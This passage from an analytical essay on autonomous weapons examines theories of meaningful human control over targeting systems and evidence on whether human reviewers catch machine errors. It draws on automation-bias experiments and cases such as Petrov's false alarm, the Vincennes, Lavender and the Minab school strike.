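The second use is harder because the drone might attack the farmers' trucks. American reviewers would have to be satisfied that the design accounts for this risk, perhaps by having the drone look for military markings or by keeping it away from villages. They could decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, because the directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Under the UN draft, the brigade would ask similar questions and would also have to consider capping the number of strikes. The self-destruct mechanism would satisfy the fourth measure. A brigade that had prepared carefully could probably use the drone under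 either text.

The campaigners' answer depends on whether anyone meaningfully controls a drone that nobody can recall, and the word "meaningful" leaves that as open as "appropriate" does. Someone who thinks control requires the power to intervene will say no, while someone who thinks it requires only that the commander understood the area, the target and the time limit may say yes.

The standards differ most on the third use. The Pentagon would require a new review for the switch from trucks to riflemen, because the set of targets has changed, but it would be the same kind of review and could reach the same result. The December draft advised against the switch if "military objects" is read literally, since a person isn't an object. That advice was gone by July. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would forbid the switch, however accurate the software was and however carefully the commander had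 planned, because the drone would be targeting people.

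## What would make human control meaningful

Suppose software proposes a strike on a building and an analyst has to approve it. His screen shows a photograph of the roof and the label "command post". He has fifteen seconds to decide and can't see what the label is based on. His superiors want a written explanation for every refusal but not for approvals. He is in the loop on the strict definition, but he controls almost nothing, since a timer that approved every target after fifteen seconds would lead to nearly the same strikes.

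The operator lacks knowledge, time and any real power to refuse, and having one of these wouldn't make up for lacking the others. If he had another hour to study the same photograph, for example, he still wouldn't know who was inside the building.

### Where the phrase comes from

Campaigners call what the analyst lacks "meaningful human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called for international law to require such control over individual attacks. The group is named after the article of Additional Protocol I that requires states to review new weapons. It may not have invented the phrase "meaningful human control", since Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* cites a text on robotic warfare that used it about a decade earlier. But the paper credits the group with putting the phrase at the centre of the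 debate.

Two years later, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button "when instructed by a computer". The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) specified that people have to control the selection and engagement of targets. An officer could not learn from either statement how much the analyst would need to know.

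Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, were more specific. Michael Horowitz, who later updated the Pentagon's directive, and Paul Scharre studied what the advocates had said and how armed forces already used their weapons. They concluded that meaningful human control has three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
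2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. The design and testing of the weapon, and the training of its operators, give people effective control over its use.

The analyst fails at least the second requirement. But Horowitz and Scharre accept that a fighter pilot has meaningful control when he fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range, although he may have only seconds to decide and knows about the aircraft only through sensors and computers. Haste and dependence on machines therefore don't rule out control by themselves. The pilot presumably does better than the analyst because he has trained on the radar and knows when not to trust it.

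People who accept these components can still disagree about why they matter. Horowitz and Scharre found that some advocates saw meaningful human control as a way to make weapons comply with existing law. Others, whom they call maximalists, wanted a new rule under which a weapon could be illegal even if it obeyed the rest of the law of war. Horowitz and Scharre found three possible reasons for such a rule in the literature: nobody might be accountable for a malfunction, some decisions about killing are moral judgements that people ought to make, and a faulty weapon might hit many wrong targets.

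### Tracking and tracing

The most developed theory of meaningful human control comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Their 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, starts from the debate about free will, where philosophers have long asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. They side with compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, like everything else in nature.

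They build on a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a person in the street needs rescuing and still be unable to leave the house, so his decision-making doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the process isn't his own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because he has adopted the coin toss as his own method.

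Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act. They count the weapon, its software and its operators as one system, which has to meet two conditions for human control to be meaningful.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. It has to register the facts that matter, and it has to behave differently when those facts give people a reason to want something different. To say what registering a fact involves, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a viewer sees Federer win match point at Wimbledon and switches off. In fact rain had stopped the match, and the BBC was showing last year's final. Federer goes on to win this year too, so the viewer's belief is true, but he doesn't know it, because he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.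 A targeting system that reports whether children are present has to pass a similar test:

- if children were present, it would report them;
- if no children were present, it would not report any.

The test is about what a system would do in different circumstances, so a good record doesn't prove that it passes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. They don't require perfect reliability, and they let designers set a threshold suited to the purpose.

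*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may legitimately hold him to account for those effects. The person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver can't control his car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving.

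The same person has to understand both what a weapon can do and their own responsibility for using it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one understands both, so no one is in a position to prevent the accident.

An attack can be under human control in this sense and still be wrong. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon can't distinguish civilians from soldiers, and uses it because that suits her plan. The weapon is doing what she wants, and she is plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that her crime is under meaningful human control.

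### A captain, an analyst and a swarm

Their article doesn't discuss the three cases below, but the two conditions apply to them fairly directly.

Suppose a warship is crossing open ocean, far from any air route, and its captain switches the defensive gun to automatic. The gun fires at anything that approaches the ship at high speed on a collision course. The captain wants to destroy incoming missiles and hit nothing else. In this setting the gun's rule selects almost exactly those targets, so the system tracks her reasons. She has seen the gun in trials, knows it can't recognise a friendly aircraft, and has ordered her own helicopter to stay on deck. She also knows she will have to answer for whatever the gun hits, so the tracing condition holds as well. Both conditions would still hold if the operator left the console unattended.

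Tracking depends on the surroundings as much as on the gun. In a strait full of low-flying aircraft, the same rule might pick out the wrong objects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself.

The analyst with fifteen seconds is in the loop, but his control isn't meaningful. Suppose the building used to be a command post but became a school last year, and nobody updated the data. The software will report a command post and the analyst will approve the strike. Even if the building is still a command post and the strike is lawful, the system isn't tracking the relevant fact, because it would have struck a school too. The analyst and the software are right only by luck, as the tennis viewer was.

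Tracing probably fails too. The analyst expects the blame for a bad strike but doesn't know how the software assigns its labels, while the programmers know this and never think about the strike. Tracing could succeed higher up, if a general knows how often the labels are wrong and has ordered fifteen-second approvals anyway. Someone might then say that the system also satisfies tracking, because the general wanted many strikes and accepted the errors, and the system responds well to those reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track the *relevant* moral reasons, and they admit that people may disagree about which reasons, and whose, are relevant. The dispute over control is therefore partly moral, and testing the software can't settle that part.

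The third case is a swarm of drones that updates its own software in flight, learning from each attack what a rocket launcher looks like. After an hour it has found that vehicles parked beside radio masts are usually launchers, so it attacks an ambulance parked beside one. As with the wolves and the snow, it has learned to track the wrong thing. The designers knew what the swarm could do when it took off, but nobody can know what it can do now. Even if the commander fully accepts that she will take the blame, tracing fails because she can't understand what she is answering for. A supervisor with a stop button would help only if he could see that the swarm had begun to go wrong.

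On this account, a human in the loop is neither sufficient nor necessary for meaningful human control. The analyst is in the loop and the system still fails, while the captain's gun can meet both conditions with nobody in the loop. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present these conditions only as necessary, however, so there may be others. They explicitly reject the view of Peter Asaro, a prominent critic of autonomous weapons, that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

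They are also wary of the opposite view, that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures has all the control she needs. She would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can obey the law in this particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether her staff could switch it off in time. A procedure can require her to know all this even if she has no way of knowing it. In 2018 they concluded that a robot of that time would not be under meaningful human control if it started attacks without supervision in an unpredictable environment. They left open the possibility that better weapons, training and institutions might change the answer.

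### Different amounts of control for different weapons

In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that any one formula for human control can fit every weapon. In 2019 they proposed starting instead from the person's roles. The person acts as a fail-safe, stopping a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians. The person can also be held legally accountable, and ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes decisions about people's lives.

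They then sort weapons into five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and say when each would be acceptable.

| Level | What happens | When acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| L2 | Software suggests several targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Targets that people chose at the planning stage; some settings without civilians |
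| L4 | Software selects and attacks; a person supervises and can abort | Defence, for example against incoming rockets |
| L5 | Software selects and attacks within its mission, with no further human involvement | Never |

The default of level 1 or 2 is stricter than requiring a human in the loop, because level 3 also has one. A weapon at level 3, where the operator can only approve or reject the machine's choice, needs an exception that states have agreed on. The exceptions depend on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. If a weapon loiters, learns or operates in a swarm, that is a reason to return to level 1 or 2.

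The difference between levels 2 and 3 could be meaningless in practice, because an analyst who picks one of five labels in fifteen seconds knows no more than one who approves a single label. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to prevent this by separately requiring that training teach operators to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and that the software present its data and reasons in a form people can understand. They acknowledge that the learning systems of the time could not easily meet the second requirement.

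Their scheme also leads to a different judgement about the captain's gun. With an operator at the console, the gun is at level 4, which they accept for defensive systems. If the operator leaves, it moves to level 5 and becomes unacceptable, however well the captain understands it. They have a reason to insist on the operator, because understanding the gun beforehand doesn't let anyone stop it when it does something unforeseen. But against a fast missile the operator may have five seconds to act, and requiring one may then add little human control.

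### Deciding in advance

If there is no time for judgement during an attack, people might exercise it beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which commanders authorise what an autonomous weapon may do in situations where nobody will be able to follow events. She models it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient says which treatments she would want if she could no longer decide for herself.

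She has three such situations in mind: a weapon that acts too fast for a person, a large number of systems acting at once, and an underwater drone that does so little for weeks that no one could keep paying attention. Before signing the directive, the responsible people would work with the system in trials and simulations that run at a human pace. Engineers would slow down a burst of defensive fire and speed up a month underwater, so that officers could review each decision and judge whether it was lawful. They would authorise the weapon only if they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that people would answer for its use.

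This would be much better preparation than a briefing and a signature, and it suits the captain's gun very well. The medical comparison is less reassuring, because a patient accepts risks to her own body, whereas a commander's directive imposes them on other people. Also, if something unforeseen happens, a doctor can consider what the patient would have wanted, while the weapon has only its instructions. Devitt describes how to write directives but leaves open which uses they should forbid.

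*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command". In Australian military doctrine, command covers responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is narrower and means directing how subordinates carry out their orders. Many Western armed forces practise "mission command", which goes back to the Prussian army. The commander explains the purpose of an operation and how much risk to accept, and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve that purpose. Hepworth and colleagues think people should increasingly direct capable machines this way. They object that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them.

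That is a fair description of a rule that requires a person to approve every shot, but not of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which doesn't require anyone to be present. The word "command" also brings in assumptions. Mission command works partly because a lieutenant can understand why his colonel wants the bridge, notice when the reason no longer applies, and refuse an order to fire on refugees. If he does fire on them, a court can try him. A drone may be able to carry out an instruction as flexibly as the lieutenant, but a court can't try it. Hepworth and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty, answering "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

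### Wood's case for weapons off the loop

Wood (2026) goes further and argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon even when nobody can guide it or stop it after launch. He begins with the phrase "individual attacks" in Article 36's original demand. He calls a rule requiring human involvement in every attack a "ban in disguise", because no autonomous weapon could meet it. Such a rule would also prohibit missile defences that armed forces have used for decades. He notes, though, that Human Rights Watch has said openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control.

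The main example in his positive argument is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. The people who launch it know this, so they keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. They limit its range and set a time for it to switch off. They can also require matching readings from several sensors before it attacks, and give it a list of markings that identify what it must never strike. Each measure removes some of the things that could go wrong, so by the time the weapon is launched, what it might hit is close to what the commander wants to hit.

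Wood, borrowing terms from Sean Welsh, says that people must be in the "policy loop", where they set the weapon's rules, but needn't be in the "firing loop", where the weapon applies them. He compares the commander to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which the enemy is shooting. The soldier can't predict where each fragment will go, and a civilian may be inside. If the grenade kills that civilian, we still think the soldier controlled the weapon, but took a risk with the outcome. Wood calls a weapon used in this way "will-extending".

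Wood contrasts this with "will-offloading", which he worries about in the analyst's case. Someone who launches an off-the-loop weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, because there will be no second chance, whereas someone who approves a list does so after the software has framed the decision and can easily defer to it. Wood doesn't think all decision-support software has this effect, but he considers it a greater hazard than many people assume, even though a person makes every final choice.

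He requires that the users be competent and act in good faith. He excludes weapons that learn in the field, so his argument does not cover the swarm. He also says that other legal or ethical principles may forbid a weapon even if people control it.

Wood rejects the tracking condition, arguing that weapons needn't respond to moral reasons any more than thermostats do. Suppose he sets his office thermostat and forgets that a visiting colleague has an illness that makes cold dangerous. The thermostat doesn't respond to that moral reason, but it is still under his control, and the failure is his. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the system they have in mind includes Wood himself, and that this larger system did fail to respond. They also disagree with Wood less than he suggests. They condemned unsupervised attacks by the robots of 2018 in unpredictable surroundings, and they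 might well accept his example of an anti-tank weapon used at night on an empty plain.

Amoroso and Tamburrini raised a harder objection in 2019, though they were criticising the Dutch "wider loop", not replying to Wood. They argued that a state can fulfil its duty of care towards civilians only if its personnel can influence what happens. Once they release a weapon that they can't recall, the state still has that duty but can no longer fulfil it. Amoroso and Tamburrini were thinking particularly of loitering weapons.

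The objection would apply to Wood's example if rain were forecast. The commander launches at night because farmers are usually asleep then, but they are out bringing in the harvest before the rain, and a combine harvester is heavy and loud. Her plan was sensible, but someone watching could have called off the attack. The grenade is a poor comparison because it explodes seconds after the soldier has looked at the building, whereas a loitering weapon may act on a judgement made nine hours earlier.

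Wood accepts that commanders need to take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact grow, and says that responsible use requires narrow limits on both area and duration. That answer works well for a ten-minute flight over a plain, but for a nine-hour flight over farmland it means in effect that the commander shouldn't launch. His argument refutes the claim that an off-the-loop weapon is always out of control, but it supports using such weapons only where the facts behind the plan are likely to stay true until the weapon switches itself off.

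### Is "meaningful" too vague to apply?

Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful" unless it is refined, and recommends adopting it with a three-factor test. Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only seemed to solve problems. Amoroso and Tamburrini called it little more than an empty box, but they also saw a diplomatic advantage in its ambiguity, because it gave governments with very different views something to discuss.

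"Meaningful" is a vaguer standard than proportionality, which military lawyers apply although it gives no number for "excessive" harm. Proportionality at least requires them to weigh the harm against the military advantage, whereas "meaningful" doesn't identify anything to compare. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, explains the term by its purpose, which is to describe the kind of control that prevents situations in which no moral agent is responsible. People can use this as a test only if they already agree on when a person is responsible.

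Whether the captain's gun is under meaningful human control depends on the theory. With nobody at the console, it can satisfy both tracking and tracing, and Wood would accept it too. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it, as would anyone who demands human control over each individual attack. A treaty that required "meaningful human control" without defining it would let the navy that owned the gun decide whether it complied. All these theories, however, reject the fifteen-second approval, even though it meets the strict definition of a human in the loop.

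## Whether a person in the loop prevents errors

The simplest reason to keep a person in the loop is that he may stop the machine from attacking the wrong thing. Evidence can support or refute this claim more directly than it can the arguments about responsibility and dignity. The argument has four premises:

1. Machines that find and attack targets sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw.
2. A person on duty will notice many of these failures.
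3. That person has the time and the authority to act on what he notices.
4. He adds fewer errors of his own than he removes.

Almost everyone accepts that machines fail unexpectedly. One classifier, for example, recognised wolves by the snow around them. The other premises are about people, and they may be true for some jobs but not others. The argument also compares a machine that a person checks with the same machine working alone. Debates about autonomous weapons often confuse this comparison with the question of whether people are better than machines.

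### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where computers processed signals from early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors what was happening, and they would have had only minutes to advise the Soviet leadership. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

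Petrov later explained that he expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew that the system was new and that ground radars had detected nothing. The computers processed the satellite signals but could not assess whether starting a nuclear war with five missiles made sense. He said he had put the odds of a real attack at about even.

All four premises seem to hold here. The machine failed in an unforeseen way, and a man noticed, had a few minutes, and could call the alarm false. If he had been wrong, the radars would have detected the missiles some minutes later, leaving the leadership less time to respond. If he had wrongly confirmed the attack, nuclear war might have followed, although nobody knows what his superiors would have done.

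Still, this is one case, and it is famous because Petrov was right. He was an engineer who had worked on the instructions for the system, so he knew its weaknesses unusually well. He thought a colleague with more conventional military training might have passed the alarm on. Three weeks earlier, people had also made every decision in the attack on a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. A Soviet fighter pilot shot it down, killing all 269 people aboard.

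### What nuclear powers have promised

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia joined neither statement, and neither is a verifiable treaty.

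Petrov's job was to inform the people who would decide whether to launch. The three allies' wording covers a job like his. The Biden–Xi wording arguably doesn't, because a state could replace the duty officer with software and still leave the launch order to its president. The president would then receive the false alarm without anyone to point out that an attack with only five missiles made no sense.

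A nuclear power gives up fairly little by making such a promise. If it has missile submarines that would survive an attack, it doesn't need a computer to retaliate within seconds. A ship's crew with five seconds to stop a missile has much more to lose by waiting for a person to decide. Petrov also had only one alarm to think about, and he almost certainly saw that it mattered. An operator who gets a request every fifteen seconds has neither advantage, so whether he would notice a failure has to be tested separately.

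### Random advice from a robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how readily people give up their own judgement when a machine disagrees. The researchers told participants that they were flying a simulated armed drone and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight images of places for 650 milliseconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

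A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but the participants didn't know that its opinions were random. It disagreed with them half the time, whether or not they were right.

In the first experiment, with 135 people in a laboratory, participants changed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second, with 423 people online, participants changed their answer in 67.3% of disagreements, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than random guessing.

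Whether the robot looked human made little difference. People changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements even when the machine was motionless and displayed its assessment in a text box. Participants resisted more when their first answer had been right, and they were more reluctant to abandon an identification of civilians than one of enemies, but their accuracy still fell.

Someone who is unsure what he saw and believes the robot is better at the task has good reason to defer to it, and the online participants rated the robot's ability above their own. Their mistake was to believe this without evidence. They never learned which answers had been right, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task doesn't resemble real military targeting and that their participants weren't trained for it. But a military operator may also wait months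 to learn whether a strike hit the right people, or may never find out.

### Nine countries and a military academy

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents used an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

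Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice. Their estimated probability of doing so was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A short course on AI might therefore increase an operator's trust in an algorithm, although the differences between the groups are modest.

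These percentages measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not the advice misled them. Respondents got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, little better than guessing between two answers, and taking advice is sensible for someone who can't do the task.

Army cadets were better at the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, and compares them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. The cadets got 77% of the practice answers right, against 52% for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where everyone could see enough to check the algorithm, cadets switched to its wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials, including those with correct advice, and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice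 was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

The cadets also paid attention to whether the adviser deserved their trust. They switched in 8.5% of cases when they were told that the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when they were told that it was still being tested. The civilians switched about equally often either way. Military training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show this, because West Point also selects its students, and the civilians took the test three years earlier in several countries.

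Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected good advice in about 45% of trials and were far less likely to accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading, because the number of trials they count is almost exactly what one would expect if they had included every easy round with an algorithm, even those in which its answer matched the person's first answer. Someone who answered correctly and kept that answer after the algorithm gave the same one would then count as rejecting its advice.

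### When the people are experts

Experts can make the same mistake on tasks they perform every day. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

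Experience helped a good deal, but experts still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one when the machine's rating was wrong. Operators whose decision-support system has been right all week are in much the same position as those radiologists after the first ten images. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

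In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of X-ray interpretation, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. An AI that is usually right would therefore improve their accuracy overall. This is a reason to give people AI advice, but it doesn't show that an AI checked by people makes fewer errors than the AI alone.

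Two military studies from 2025 suggest that people don't always trust machines too much. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants trying to detect undersea threats made reasonable use of automatic cues, but the cues didn't improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, they became more confident in their false alarms. In *Robots in the moral loop*, people considered military dilemmas and received advice from a robot or a human. Many distrusted the robot's moral judgement, and one participant called it "useful for intel" but not for advice.

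That distrust offers less protection than it seems to. Targeting software usually produces factual claims, such as that a building is a command post, rather than moral advice about whether to kill someone. Those claims look like intelligence, which the same sceptical participant was willing to rely on.

### A reviewer who catches three errors in ten

Even a reviewer who misses most errors may be worth having. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong because, for example, the building is a school or the truck belongs to a farmer. A reviewer rejects 30 of the 100 wrong targets. He also rejects 45 of the 900 right ones, because a photograph was blurred or something made him uneasy. The force strikes the remaining 925 targets, of which 70 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 7.6%.

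| | Strikes | Wrong strikes | Share wrong | Right targets rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| The reviewer | 925 | 70 | 7.6% | 45 |
| Someone who rejects 75 targets at random | 925 | 92.5 on average | 10% | 67.5 on average |
| The reviewer, with a list twice as long | 1,850 | 140 | 7.6% | 90 |

The reviewer has prevented 30 wrong strikes. This is much better than rejecting targets at random, which would leave the share of wrong strikes unchanged. But to bring that share below 1% without rejecting any more of the right targets, he would have to catch 92 of the 100 errors.

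He has also made more mistakes than he has corrected, since he stopped 30 wrong strikes but let 45 real targets go. Taken literally, the fourth premise is false here. Most people would still want him there, because killing a farmer is worse than missing a truck. So whether he does more good than harm depends on how bad each kind of mistake is as well as how many he makes. The judgement could be different if the targets he let go were missiles about to hit a ship.

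Suppose the software then improves, so that only 10 targets in 1,000 are wrong, while the reviewer rejects wrong and right targets at the same rates as before. He now stops 3 wrong strikes and rejects about 50 right targets. As the software becomes more accurate, a larger share of his rejections are mistaken, and if its accuracy also makes him less watchful, he will stop even fewer wrong strikes. The argument that human review prevents errors can therefore weaken as machines improve. It stays strong where a single wrong attack would be catastrophic, as it would have been in Petrov's case.

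The last row of the table shows another way the benefit can disappear. If commanders feel safe with a reviewer in place and therefore double the number of targets, the share of wrong strikes remains 7.6%, but their number reaches 140. The shorter list with no reviewer would have led to 100 wrong strikes.

### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew rejected this identification. According to the U.S. Navy's inquiry, though, the crew had to identify the aircraft themselves from the system's data. The system's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but some of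 the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, and one had picked up a military code that probably came from another aircraft.

The captain had about four minutes, and nobody on the aircraft answered the ship's radio warnings. The inquiry concluded that, under stress, the crew had unconsciously made the data fit the attack they expected. The crew added an error that was not in the machine's data. This doesn't prove that the ship's system would have done better without them, since a system following a simple automatic rule might also have fired at an unidentified aircraft that was approaching and didn't reply.

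In 2003, having people in the loop did not prevent American Patriot missiles from shooting down two friendly aircraft. A Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radars, and its crew fired, killing both men aboard. Ten days later, another Patriot missile hit a U.S. Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. They say an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to these failures.

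The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot crew that shot it down had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal had failed and the battery's communications were limited, so the crew had little information that could have shown the computer to be wrong. On the Vincennes, the ship's computer had the correct data, but the crew misread them. Advice to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew but not the Patriot crew, so a general rule about how much to trust machines can't prevent both kinds of accident.

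### What reporters and the army say about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time, and approved it for wide use anyway. One said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mainly making sure the person was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours.

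The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing a later Washington Post investigation, think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. They think what mattered was how much confidence in an identification commanders required before a strike.

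Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the army's records. If the officers' account is right, the person in the loop could catch little more than a few obvious mistakes, such as a woman on the list. If commanders deliberately accepted a one-in-ten error rate, giving each reviewer more time would not have been enough, because the commanders would have been telling him to approve targets with that level of doubt. He might have noticed that an identification was weak but had no authority to reject it.

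### AI in the Iran campaign, and the school at Minab

American forces used AI heavily in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Their main tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines information from many sources and helps staff to process targets. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, an American corps using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the invasion of Iraq with about twenty people instead of more than 2,000. Before the attack on Iran, staff did in minutes much of the work on target lists that had once taken hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

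On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Most of what is publicly known about the cause comes from a single Bloomberg investigation, which other outlets have repeated. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that the investigation drew on accounts from more than two dozen current and former officials. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by mid-October, and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that senior officials meant to wait until after the November midterms.

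According to these officials, the building had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. Commercial satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* explains that an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached anyone who could act on it.

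Some staff at U.S. Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly expected the AI system Maven to flag old or contradictory intelligence, but it didn't. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Zee News also reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself.

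The doctrine expects people to catch the machine's mistakes, but at Minab, if the officials are right, people relied on the machine to catch a human mistake, which it had not been built to do. The AI did not cause the strike in any simple sense, because officers working from paper would have found the same wrong entry in the database. They might have had longer to look at it, but the order for an overwhelming first assault also cut the time available. AI alone can't explain that order, or why nobody from the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm, which had lost staff, reviewed the site.

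### Arkin's claim that machines could behave better

People make so many of these errors that some researchers want machines to take over more of the decision. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, made the best-known case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't claim they would be perfect.

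Arkin's reasons are mostly about what a robot lacks. A frightened soldier may shoot at a figure in a doorway because waiting could get him killed, whereas an army can let a robot wait and accept its loss. A robot has no friends to avenge, and it would not distort its data to fit an expected attack, as Arkin says people did in the Vincennes case. He also cites an American survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and about one in ten reported mistreating them.

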